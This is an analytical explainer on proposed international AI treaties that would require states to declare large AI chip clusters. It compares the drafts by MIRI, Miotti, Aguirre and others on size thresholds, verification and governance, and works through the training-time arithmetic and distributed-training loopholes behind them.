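# Registers of Declared Compute Clusters in Proposed International AI Treaties

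## What a register of compute clusters is and what it is for

A register of declared compute clusters is a list of large groups of AI chips. Under a treaty, states would give this list to an international body and keep it up to date. For each group, the list would show at least the chips' location, type and number. The idea comes from arms control. A state can more easily convince others that it is keeping to an agreed limit if they know what it owns and where.

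No treaty in force requires a register of compute clusters. The idea appears only in drafts and proposals, most of them by researchers outside government. One of the fullest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers think that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China, but conceded that the political will for it does not exist.

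Governments have so far agreed to much less. The Council of Europe (2026) counts 21 signatories to its Framework Convention on AI, which it describes as the first binding international AI treaty, but the convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026, and no date of entry into force. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The aims reported in China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) are cooperation, governance and shared benefits, and do not include declaring hardware. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue, according to ABC News' *China and the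 US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), an announcement of a November event, still described the two governments' work in those terms.

### Chips, clusters and the two ways of using them

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic inside AI models, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. The American company Nvidia designs the great majority of them. One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so operators connect many with fast links to form a cluster. A cluster can range from a few servers in a university building to a data center with more than 100,000 chips.

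Training means making a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs improve. It includes both the long initial run (pre-training) and later, usually shorter runs that modify an existing model (post-training). Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program.

Training a frontier model, one near the limit of what AI can do at the time, uses a great many chips for months. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. A researcher told the magazine that a training run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips of the kind now in use.

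Inference runs on the same hardware as training. The article quotes one estimate that 44% of OpenAI's computing capacity went to serving users. This is a problem for any treaty that would restrict training but let inference continue, as Scher and colleagues propose, because the presence of a large cluster doesn't show what its owner is using it for.

### Measuring computation

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a single multiplication. Total FLOP measures how much computation a training run used. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster can compute. The two are as easy to confuse as the length of a journey and the speed of a car, and proposals use both: total FLOP for limits on training, and usually FLOP/s for the size of a cluster. A simple product connects them:

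total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

Chips differ in speed, so a count of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity. Capacity is usually measured instead in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a chip twice as fast counts as two. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, also uses the H100 as its standard. Analysts can also use the unit to express capacity estimated from other evidence. For example, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts the total electric power that OpenAI had disclosed for its data centers to roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

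Scher and colleagues calculated how much training 16 H100s could do, assuming that the chips run at half of peak speed and use 8-bit numbers, which they process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Such a cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. The table applies the same assumptions to larger clusters. Its last column is for the training run of xAI's Grok 4, which at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP is the largest for which Epoch AI lists a figure.

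| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5×10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 59 days |

Real runs on large clusters would take longer, because coordinating more chips wastes some of their time. Even so, the spread in training times explains why proposals focus on large clusters, since a few servers would be too slow to repeat a frontier training run in practice.

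### Why states would count chips

AI improves through better algorithms, better data and more computation. A treaty could try to limit any of these, but computing hardware is the easiest to count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares compute with uranium and lists four features that other inputs to AI lack: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

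Compute is detectable partly because large clusters need a lot of electricity and cooling. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock. Compute is also excludable, meaning that others can keep a would-be user from having it, because a chip can be in only one data center at a time and a seller can refuse to ship it. It is quantifiable because engineers can measure the speed and memory of chips and the bandwidth of the links between them.

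Advanced chips are easier to track because a few companies dominate their supply chain. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and two or three firms dominate the special memory they need. China's emerging domestic supply chain is an exception. The chips are also expensive, so large purchases usually leave invoices. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and a large cluster needs thousands.

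Code has none of these properties. Anyone who holds a file can copy it at almost no cost, and people can share a new training method across borders just by talking. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they chose to limit the amount of computation used to train it as a proxy.

Cluster size becomes a less reliable proxy for AI ability as algorithms improve. By one cited estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years, a cluster one twenty-seventh the size could do the same job in the same time. A register with a fixed minimum size would therefore miss more and more of the clusters that matter, which is one reason the draft treaty combines hardware rules with restrictions on research. Because there is no sharp line between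 AI chips and other advanced chips, the draft's rules are based on a cluster's total capacity rather than how its hardware is labeled.

### Three duties that are easy to confuse

A declaration is a state's formal statement to the treaty body of what it holds or how it is using those holdings. Only parties, the states that have joined the treaty, make declarations. A party would be responsible for everything in its jurisdiction, including private companies, so the US government, if it joined, would have to declare clusters owned by Microsoft or Google.

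Writers often run together three separate obligations under the heading of declaring compute:

- Listing clusters. The state hands over an inventory of its hardware and corrects it as chips arrive, move or wear out.
- Reporting use. The state, or the operator of the cluster, declares what the chips are running: a training run of a certain size, for instance, or inference for paying customers.
- Keeping chips only at listed sites. The state undertakes that no cluster above a certain size will exist anywhere else.

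*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and five include reporting of compute use. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues, which includes both, would also consolidate chips into monitored facilities.

An inventory of clusters can be accurate and still reveal nothing about a forbidden training run at one of the listed sites. It may not even show which developer is involved, since cloud companies own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, as Epoch AI notes. Someone therefore has to report separately how the clusters are used.

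The duty to keep chips at listed sites also serves to limit the number of sites. A state that only has to keep an inventory may scatter its clusters across hundreds of buildings, provided it records them all. Under the Scher draft, the treaty body could tell that state to gather its chips into fewer places, because inspectors cannot watch hundreds of sites at once. This duty is the most intrusive of the three duties, since some owners would have to hand over their machines to a larger facility and use them remotely.

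### Correct and complete

Suppose a state declares nine clusters, and inspectors visit all nine and find exactly the chips on the list. The declaration is correct, but it is incomplete if the state left out a tenth cluster, and counting chips at the nine declared sites may not reveal the omission. A state could also list all ten sites but understate the number of chips at one of them, which would make the declaration complete but incorrect.

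These terms come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA (2013) holds that it has both the right and the obligation under its comprehensive agreements with states to verify correctness and completeness. This means it must look for diversion from declared activities and for undeclared activities.

In a 2003 article for the IAEA, Richard Hooper, a former director in its safeguards department, described how the agency learned that checking a state's declaration does not show whether the declaration is complete. For decades, inspectors checked each state's initial report location by location and tacitly assumed it was complete. Then, in the early 1990s, the discovery of a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which was bound by treaty not to have one, showed how little inspectors could learn about undeclared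 sites under this system. The agency began to compare each declaration with all its other information, including operating records, production and import figures, satellite images and environmental samples. In 1997 its board approved a model protocol that gave inspectors wider access.

Hooper contrasts South Africa with North Korea. South Africa cooperated through a long and difficult review that ended successfully. North Korea cooperated much less once problems surfaced, and by 2003 the agency still could not conclude whether the country's first report was complete. Hooper thought the problem could not be solved without a high level of cooperation from the state itself, which a chip register between rivals may not get.

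For chips, the closest equivalent to the agency's cross-check is comparing what states declare with what factories have made. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of these 4.5 million chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, but there are enough of them to fill several very large clusters. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if inspectors cannot find hidden facilities, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show."

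### The two proposed uses

Proponents want a register, first of all, to enforce a training limit, a cap on the total FLOP that anyone may use to train one AI model. Nobody outside a data center can see total FLOP directly, but outsiders can learn the speed of the hardware from an accurate register, and multiplying speed by time gives the most computation that a site could have done. That maximum may be low enough to reassure inspectors about a very small cluster, but not about a large one, since by the table's arithmetic 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass the Scher draft's limit in under three hours. The register therefore cannot enforce the limit by itself, but it gives inspectors the addresses at which to check what the chips are running and a way to judge which sites need constant attention.

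The other use of a register is to verify a pause. In a pause, states would agree to stop training more capable models for a time, while perhaps continuing to run the ones they have. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. A government that had stopped would need a way to prove it, and a complete register would give its rivals a finite list of sites to check. Inspectors would confirm that the chips at each site were doing permitted work. Where they could not be sure, the draft would require the operator to switch the chips off and inspectors to verify that they stayed off.

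Switched-off chips can be turned back on, however. A register would also let the other parties estimate the breakout time, which is how long a state would need to finish the forbidden training after deciding to break the limits. With 100,000 H100-equivalents and a training method ready, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about two months.

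## The proposals and what each asks states to declare

Proposals for an international body to oversee large AI projects came before proposals for a register. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, called for "something like an IAEA" to oversee any project above a certain level of ability or computing resources. The body could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers release their models. The three thought that tracking compute and energy use would help make this workable, but they did not propose that states declare their clusters. They expected companies to adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries to follow.

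They also wanted development to continue under supervision, arguing that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime and that even this might fail. Most of the people who have since drafted a duty to declare hardware want to stop or cap frontier development instead.

### Declaring to an agency that does not exist yet

Later the same year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) included such a duty in a treaty text. Under Article V, each state would report the location and size of its large concentrations of advanced hardware to "relevant international authorities". The reports would help enforce a training limit on both civilian and military projects. Developers could continue training in a band below the limit if they met national safety rules.

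Article V requires a reporting procedure that lets others check declared facilities and detect secret ones. But it doesn't define a large concentration or set a date for the first report. The treaty also doesn't specify who would receive the reports, and Article VI only commits states to negotiate in good faith over an agency. In the meantime, a state that suspected someone of building highly dangerous AI would tell the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and three other countries can each veto a response. One advantage of such a loose text is that governments could sign it before settling the harder arguments about who would run the agency.

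Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, had already proposed a far more ambitious institution. MAGIC would be a single, heavily guarded research facility, the only place in the world allowed to train AI above the limit. Governments would order cloud companies to block oversized training runs everywhere else, and member states would check each other's enforcement. States would have to declare little at first because, Hausenloy and colleagues argue, cloud companies already track the size of training runs for their own business. But that check would miss anyone who trains on their own hardware. To make the ban last, members would also monitor the supply of AI chips, for example by building a "chip directory".

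*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a paper addressed to the British government's AI Safety Summit, combined the two ideas. MAGIC would administer the training limit and supervise projects somewhat below it, either directly or through regulators it had certified. The attraction is that researchers inside MAGIC could work slowly, since nobody outside would be allowed to overtake them. But Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single central project might make slower progress on safety than many separate groups with different approaches.

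*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024), a longer plan, followed in October 2024. Its first phase would bar superintelligence, with the aim that nobody develops it for 20 years. The next phase would add international institutions to keep these controls from collapsing under rivalry between states. In the last phase, scientists would work on AI that people can control.

### Reports from owners and manufacturers

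Companies could report instead of states, which suits proposals for a licence system where regulators approve individual projects. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) suggests that national regulators could require reports on how data centers are used, alongside risk assessments and approval in advance. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. A separate agreement would restrict the spread of advanced chips, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts the spread of nuclear weapons.

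*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also proposes a treaty with oversight above a compute threshold. According to the summary of its recommendations in *New AI safety treaty paper out*, cloud companies would tell a designated authority how much compute their customers had used.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes starting in the United States. American companies would register their large training runs in a government database, and the custodians of AI hardware would report how much computation it had performed. The United States, China and any other country able to make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the IAEA. Custodians would then report to both their national agency and an office in the international one. Later, the hardware would send its figures directly to the international office. Chips in large clusters would also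 need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The reports would support two caps, one on training and one on how fast anyone may run a model.

Automatic reporting would give governments less opportunity to alter the figures, but it depends on hardware that its owner cannot tamper with. Scher and colleagues doubt that remote checks would work if inspectors did not know where the chips were, since an owner could decline to install the new firmware. If they are right, reporting how chips are used would also require a register of where they are.

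*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes two registers to support a pause on training above a threshold. For the first, chip makers would tell an international body how many high-performance chips they had produced, the chips' specifications, and who had bought them. Each chip would get a cryptographic identifier when it was made. The second register would record each chip's owner, location, declared purpose and every transfer throughout its working life. The body running the register might have no power to punish states, so national regulators and customs officers would act on its warnings.

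Under this design, the count begins with the manufacturer, so nobody has to trust a state's own first count of its chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that tracking would have to be automated, because manufacturers make millions of AI chips a year and the chips are easy to move. The bigger gap is the chips that companies sold before the system existed. Scher and colleagues disagree with people who expect new chips to outnumber the old ones so quickly that the old ones won't matter. They argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world's total. A hidden cluster big enough for a forbidden run would still be dangerous even if others had built bigger ones.

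### From an agency to a coalition

Treaty drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used two institutional designs in 2025. In August, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) presented a draft creating an international body modeled on the IAEA. The September draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, kept that design and called the body the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). The draft accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In November, Scher and colleagues replaced the agency with a coalition led by the United States and China.

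Both drafts aim for a halt. They ban training above a limit and require states to gather their covered chip clusters into declared facilities, in almost the same words. The September draft assigns monitoring of the chips to the ISIA, while the November draft assigns it to the parties, with the coalition's technical body coordinating the work.

| Proposal | Who declares | To whom | What they declare | What it would enforce |
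|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not specified | An agency like the IAEA | Not specified | Safety standards and audits |
| Miotti's treaty | States | International authorities, with an agency to be negotiated | Amount and location of hardware | A cap, with regulation below it |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Cloud companies, under national law | Governments, which check each other | Size of training runs | A halt outside one joint facility |
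| Aguirre | Custodians of hardware | A national and an international agency | Computation performed | Caps on training and on running speed |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chip makers, then owners | An international registry | Output, sales, owners, locations and purposes | A pause |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | States | The ISIA | Facilities that hold clusters | A halt |
| Scher and colleagues | States | The coalition's technical body | A register of clusters | A halt |

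### The case for a broad agency

The ISIA would have a Conference of the Parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. Every party would have one vote in the conference, which would meet at least once a year to set policy, adopt the budget and elect members of the council. Five of the council's 15 seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten to elected states from around the world. The secretariat, under a Director-General, would do the daily work, including receiving declarations and monitoring the chips.

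No state would have a veto. The council would need a majority to approve a challenge inspection, and two-thirds to appoint or dismiss the Director-General. If the United States or China came under suspicion, the other members could therefore send inspectors to a site there even if that country voted against it. The council could also tighten the technical rules by majority vote if it failed to reach consensus within 24 hours.

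An agency with broad membership makes it harder for a powerful state to protect its own violations. It also gives smaller states a reason to join. Hausenloy and colleagues made this argument for MAGIC, which they thought the United States and China could champion as long as all other nations could take part. A worldwide ban works only if other countries apply it too, and those countries would gain a say in a technology they can't influence alone. Developing countries also have little power over the companies that build AI, although they may suffer some of the worst damage from it.

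The two countries with the most to declare might never join, because they would hold only two of the 15 votes in a body that could order searches of some of their most valuable facilities, and states with hardly any AI chips could outvote them. Without them, the agency would have little to inspect, however fair its constitution. The September draft also needs a new organisation from the first day. According to its notes, the IAEA was already more than ten years old when the NPT gave it new functions, while AI has no such body to build on.

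### The case for a council of two

Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that would initially consist of the United States and China, the states whose participation matters most. The council would set policy, adopt the budget, approve challenge inspections and appoint the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body (CTB). Its decisions would require consensus, and each member could veto the CTB's decisions.

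The CTB would run the system from day to day. Parties would send it their registers, and it would coordinate inspections, collect information about possible violations and propose changes to the technical rules. It would have separate divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use and controlling research, among other tasks. If delay would be dangerous, the Director-General could immediately change the training limit or the minimum size of a declared cluster. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

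The main argument for this design is that neither government would have to entrust its security to a majority of other states. Each would also use its own intelligence services to verify compliance, alongside the CTB. With so few members, the council could act quickly in a field that changes fast. Scher and colleagues expect that the two countries together could bring in nearly all the others through security benefits, access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and, if necessary, sanctions.

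They add that the consensus rule would protect the agreement from short-term pressure to relax its limits. The rule would also let either member block tighter limits, including the lower thresholds that would be needed as algorithms improve. An emergency change by the Director-General would last only a month. As Article III is written, either member could also refuse a challenge inspection on its own territory. The other government would then have to rely on its own intelligence and on the implied threat that the agreement would collapse.

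Taiwan is another difficulty, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could cover its chip factories, but unlike the nuclear one, it would place Taiwan under a council on which Beijing has a veto.

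### Would a two-state council be unfair to everyone else?

The coalition would bind countries that had little say in its decisions. The council could amend the agreement by consensus of its members. Other parties could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. All parties could attend a review conference every three years. The council could also invite selected states to join its discussions, but they could not vote.

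The effect would be clearest for a country with its own AI industry. Suppose a French company planned a medium-sized training run, which the agreement allows with approval. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. The CTB would share information about the run with both governments. Under the September draft, the ISIA would keep that information to itself unless it found a violation. If the ISIA did not respond within 30 days or ask for more time, the run could go ahead.

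France could leave the coalition after a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its covered clusters. The same rule would apply to the United States and China, but those two countries could veto amendments that might make them want to leave.

One reply to the charge of unfairness is that the ban on large training runs would apply to the council's members as much as to anyone else. In that respect the agreement would be more equal than the NPT, under which five states may keep nuclear weapons while the others promise not to acquire them. The council's members would also pay the whole regular budget. Scher and colleagues also expect the council to grow as other states use their economic and military weight to bargain for seats. But MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 restatement, describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" American and Chinese.

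These replies justify the duties well but are less convincing on who makes the decisions. Two members may agree on an emergency measure faster than fifteen, but speed is a poor reason to deny other parties a vote on amendments, which are rarely urgent. Speed also doesn't explain why American and Chinese inspectors should personally approve a permitted run in France when staff of the technical body could do so. A better explanation is that each of the two powers might suspect the other of hiding work in a friendly country and want to look for itself. That concern is reasonable, but it justifies a right to inspect the run more easily than a right to forbid it. A broader vote on amendments would take some control from the two leading powers, but it might make the agreement easier for other states to accept.

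### From voluntary disclosures to a binding register

Neither design requires governments to accept a full register at once. Scher and colleagues describe a six-stage path, which they offer as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. They think it resembles how past arms control agreements developed and lets governments act before they are willing to accept a halt.

The first stage begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders. They would promise not to use AI for certain purposes, and not to be the first to use it in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Each government would start tracking domestic AI hardware, chips and research, and would make limited declarations of what it found.

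In the second stage, the disclosures would become regular but remain confidential. Once a year, each government would tell the other about its most consequential AI systems, including their purpose, their abilities and the hardware they run on. It would also give the locations and capacities of data centers, but would not hand over algorithms or the models themselves. Each would warn the other before major training runs. Other countries could begin to disclose how many large data centers and models they had, using the reporting format the first two had worked out. This stage also includes secure channels between senior officials. The two governments agreed on a similar channel in September 2026, but without the disclosures.

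In the third stage, the two governments would test methods for verifying what chips are doing and negotiate binding limits, including the training ban and the rules for gathering chips into monitored sites. The register would become compulsory only in the fourth stage, when the agreement takes effect. The last two stages involve researching safe superintelligence and eventually introducing it.

Early disclosures could not prove that a state had hidden nothing, and Scher and colleagues think that voluntary reporting gives too little assurance between such distrustful rivals. The disclosures would still be useful as a baseline. If a government named a data center in the second stage and then left it out of its compulsory register, the other side could ask about the omission. Governments could also use the time before the agreement to collect their own intelligence on where the largest clusters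 are and compare it with the disclosures.

The drawback of a gradual path is delay. The notes to the September draft acknowledge that governments may prefer smaller steps, but advise against them on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer until it is too late. Waiting would also make the register harder to compile. Manufacturers would go on selling chips, and Scher and colleagues warn that governments may start to build large secret facilities once they recognise what superintelligence would mean for their power. The early stages would therefore help most if they covered the locations of the largest data centers, which is one of the measures Scher and colleagues think countries could take today.

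## How large a cluster must be before it is declared

A register can leave out small clusters of AI chips. Scher and colleagues would exempt any group of chips with no more speed or memory than 16 H100s, and other proposals set the threshold at a hundred or a thousand. The threshold depends on the training limit that the register supports. A cluster can go undeclared if reaching that limit would take it too long to be worthwhile for anyone.

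### From the training limit to the size line

The earlier formula for total FLOP, rearranged, gives the waiting time:

time to reach the limit = limit in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of the peak achieved)

Sixteen H100s running at half their 8-bit speed together perform 1.58×10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate, as the earlier table shows, they take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins under the Scher draft, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins.

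If the threshold for declaring a cluster were 1,000 H100s, someone could break the ban in 12 days using undeclared chips, or in 2.8 hours if the threshold were 100,000. With a threshold of 16, an owner could still reach the monitored level unnoticed, which Scher and colleagues accept, but they say reaching the banned level would be "somewhat impractical".

They also chose 16 because very few individuals own that many H100s, so hobbyists would not exceed the threshold by accident, and because smaller clusters are harder to find. They call their numbers guesses and say the threshold might have to be lowered to 8.

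The two-year figure also assumes that developers train with 8-bit numbers. Training with 16-bit numbers would take four years. It would take one year if developers learned to train with 4-bit numbers on chips that process them twice as fast as 8-bit ones. The draft counts each low-precision operation in full, so using smaller numbers would not let developers fit more training under the limit, but it would let them reach the limit sooner.

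The size threshold gives less protection to the draft's separate limit on post-training, which is 10²³ FLOP and applies to models that existed before the agreement. Sixteen H100s would reach that limit in 73 days, so someone with an undeclared cluster and a downloaded model could break it.

Whether two years would deter anyone depends on how fast the rest of the field is moving. A developer who starts a very long run today may lose to one who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting. It divides one by the sum of the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At current rates, the result is about four and a half months. Under the Scher draft, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6% in hardware, 50% in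 software and 3% in spending, which raises the result to 740 days. If the draft's research limits stopped software progress, the formula would give more than eleven years, longer than most AI chips stay in use. A more effective agreement therefore makes longer runs worthwhile for a cheat. MIRI points out that a 730-day run would be unprecedented and that someone might detect it before it finished.

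### What counts as one cluster

The current version of the Scher draft defines a covered chip cluster as a set of AI chips with more speed or more memory than 16 H100s. That means more than 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or more than 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of memory belonging to the AI chips.

Chips count as a single networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are physically in the same place.
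- The links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.
- Their owner has networked them to work on the same task.

Earlier versions of the draft counted only computing speed. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, recommended adding memory because memory limits how large a model one site can train. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are together slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 GB of memory, about three times as much. By Rahman's estimate, the memory threshold reduces the largest model an undeclared site could hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The draft's Article V still describes exempt chips by computing capacity alone, so negotiators would have to amend it to match the new definition.

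The table applies the current definition to five cases. The speeds and memory sizes follow from Rahman's figures for each type of chip.

| Cluster | Speed (H100-equivalents) | Memory (GB) | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers with eight H100s each | 16 | 1,280 | No, exactly on both lines |
| Three such servers in one building | 24 | 1,920 | Yes |
| One GB200 NVL72 | 164 | 13,824 | Yes |
| A university's three servers with eight A100s each | 7.6 | 1,920 | Yes, because of memory |
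| 16 H100s in each of two cities, training together | 32 | 2,560 | Yes, as one cluster |

The GB200 NVL72 is a single cabinet holding 72 of Nvidia's newer chips. At half of its 8-bit speed it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten weeks, so a register under this draft would have to include individual cabinets as well as data centers. A group of up to six of these chips could go undeclared, but a seventh would put it over the memory threshold.

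Chips can count as one cluster regardless of who owns them. Scher and colleagues list three eight-chip servers "residing in the same building" as an example of a covered cluster, and do not say that one company must own them all. Two start-ups that each kept two servers in the same rented data center could therefore find that they had a covered cluster between them. A final treaty would need to define how close together chips must be to count as co-located.

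The memory threshold covers the university cluster, which the earlier definition would have excluded. A100s have no fast 8-bit mode, so the cluster's 24 chips would need more than eight years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Rahman expects little burden on ordinary users, because workstations and single eight-chip servers fall below the threshold. But a department with three old servers would have to put them in a declared facility, although they pose little danger unless someone connects them to other sites.

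In the two-city case, neither half is a covered cluster by itself, but together they count as one when they start training the same model, however slow the link between them. Under this definition, splitting a cluster to keep it off the register is already forbidden. The harder problem is detecting that two small clusters have begun to work together.

### Where other proposals put the line

Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in eight proposals. Three set a threshold in operations per second as well as a training limit. *A Narrow Path* would regulate computing above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and prohibit it above 10¹⁹. Aguirre's thresholds are 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but they apply to how fast a model runs, so they do not strictly limit cluster size.

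The table converts each size threshold to H100-equivalents and shows how long a cluster just below it would take to reach the proposal's own training limits. The times are again based on 8-bit training at half of peak speed. Since an H100's 8-bit speed is twice its 16-bit speed, each time is the training limit divided by the size threshold.

| Size line | H100-equivalents | Time to the regulated limit | Time to the prohibited limit |
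|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, declared | 16 | 7.3 days (10²² FLOP) | 2 years (10²⁴ FLOP) |
| *A Narrow Path*, regulated | 101 | 3.2 years (10²⁵ FLOP) | 317 years (10²⁷ FLOP) |
| *A Narrow Path*, prohibited | 10,100 | 12 days (10²⁵ FLOP) | 3.2 years (10²⁷ FLOP) |
| Aguirre, reported | 1,010 | 116 days (10²⁵ FLOP) | 32 years (10²⁷ FLOP) |
| Aguirre, prohibited | 101,000 | 28 hours (10²⁵ FLOP) | 116 days (10²⁷ FLOP) |

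The 16-chip line is far stricter than the others mostly because the training limit behind it is stricter. In *A Narrow Path*, a cluster just under either the lower or the upper line would need 3.2 years to reach the corresponding training limit, somewhat longer than the two years that Scher and colleagues rely on. A government that accepted a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore not need to list university servers.

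Aguirre's upper thresholds would let a developer reach the training cap in under four months. This speed matters less in a scheme where custodians report the computation itself and chips need regular permission to keep running. Limiting hardware speed is then only a backup safeguard, but the scheme depends more on accurate reports.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose pausing training above 10²⁵ FLOP but set no minimum cluster size for declaration, because their register would track each high-performance chip. Splitting a cluster would not remove any chips from the register, but tracking each chip would require far more record-keeping.

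The United States has also used a much higher threshold. According to Rahman, Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required reports on clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second with links faster than 300 gigabits per second. In 12 days, a cluster just under that threshold, with about 101,000 H100-equivalents, could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which developers had to report the training run itself. The order could give the government a list of the largest sites, but its cluster threshold was too high to enforce a training limit.

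A treaty could also start with a high threshold and lower it over time. Scher and colleagues give the example of declaring and centralising clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, then those above 10,000 in the next 30. This would give inspectors time to expand their work, but also give states more opportunity to hide chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, so it could finish many forbidden runs before it had to be declared.

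### Training across many small sites

Size thresholds are based on the assumption that a large training run needs a large cluster. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates to the model at every step, over links that carry 400 gigabits per second or more in a modern data center. A family of methods called DiLoCo reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the sites average their changes and continue from the result. In theory, connections between sites can be slower than 100 megabits per second.

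Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much computation someone could perform in about two years using sites connected at 100 megabits per second, each no faster than 16 H100s. Two sites with 16 H100s each could perform 1.3×10²⁴ FLOP with $1.6 million of hardware, and would exceed the threshold for the draft's ban after about 19 months. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take 34 sites and $31 million, and reaching 10²⁶ would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

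The larger totals overstate how good the evader's model would be. Since each site, or small group of sites, must hold a whole copy of the model, the model stays small and most of the extra computation does little to improve it. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁶ run would produce a model no better than one from a well-planned run of 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP in one place.

These results use the speed-only definition. In the 34-site case, each site has 16 GH200 chips with 2,304 GB of memory in total, and the current draft would cover all of them. Rahman calculates that under the memory threshold, a model of the same quality would require about five times as many sites, and a 10²⁵ run would cost roughly 50% more. But the threshold doesn't affect the cheapest violation, which uses two sites with 16 H100s each, because each site's memory is exactly at the threshold.

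Lowering the 25-gigabit link condition would not help much either. The simulated sites use connections 250 times slower, comparable to household broadband, so a limit low enough to include them would cover almost any pair of computers on the internet.

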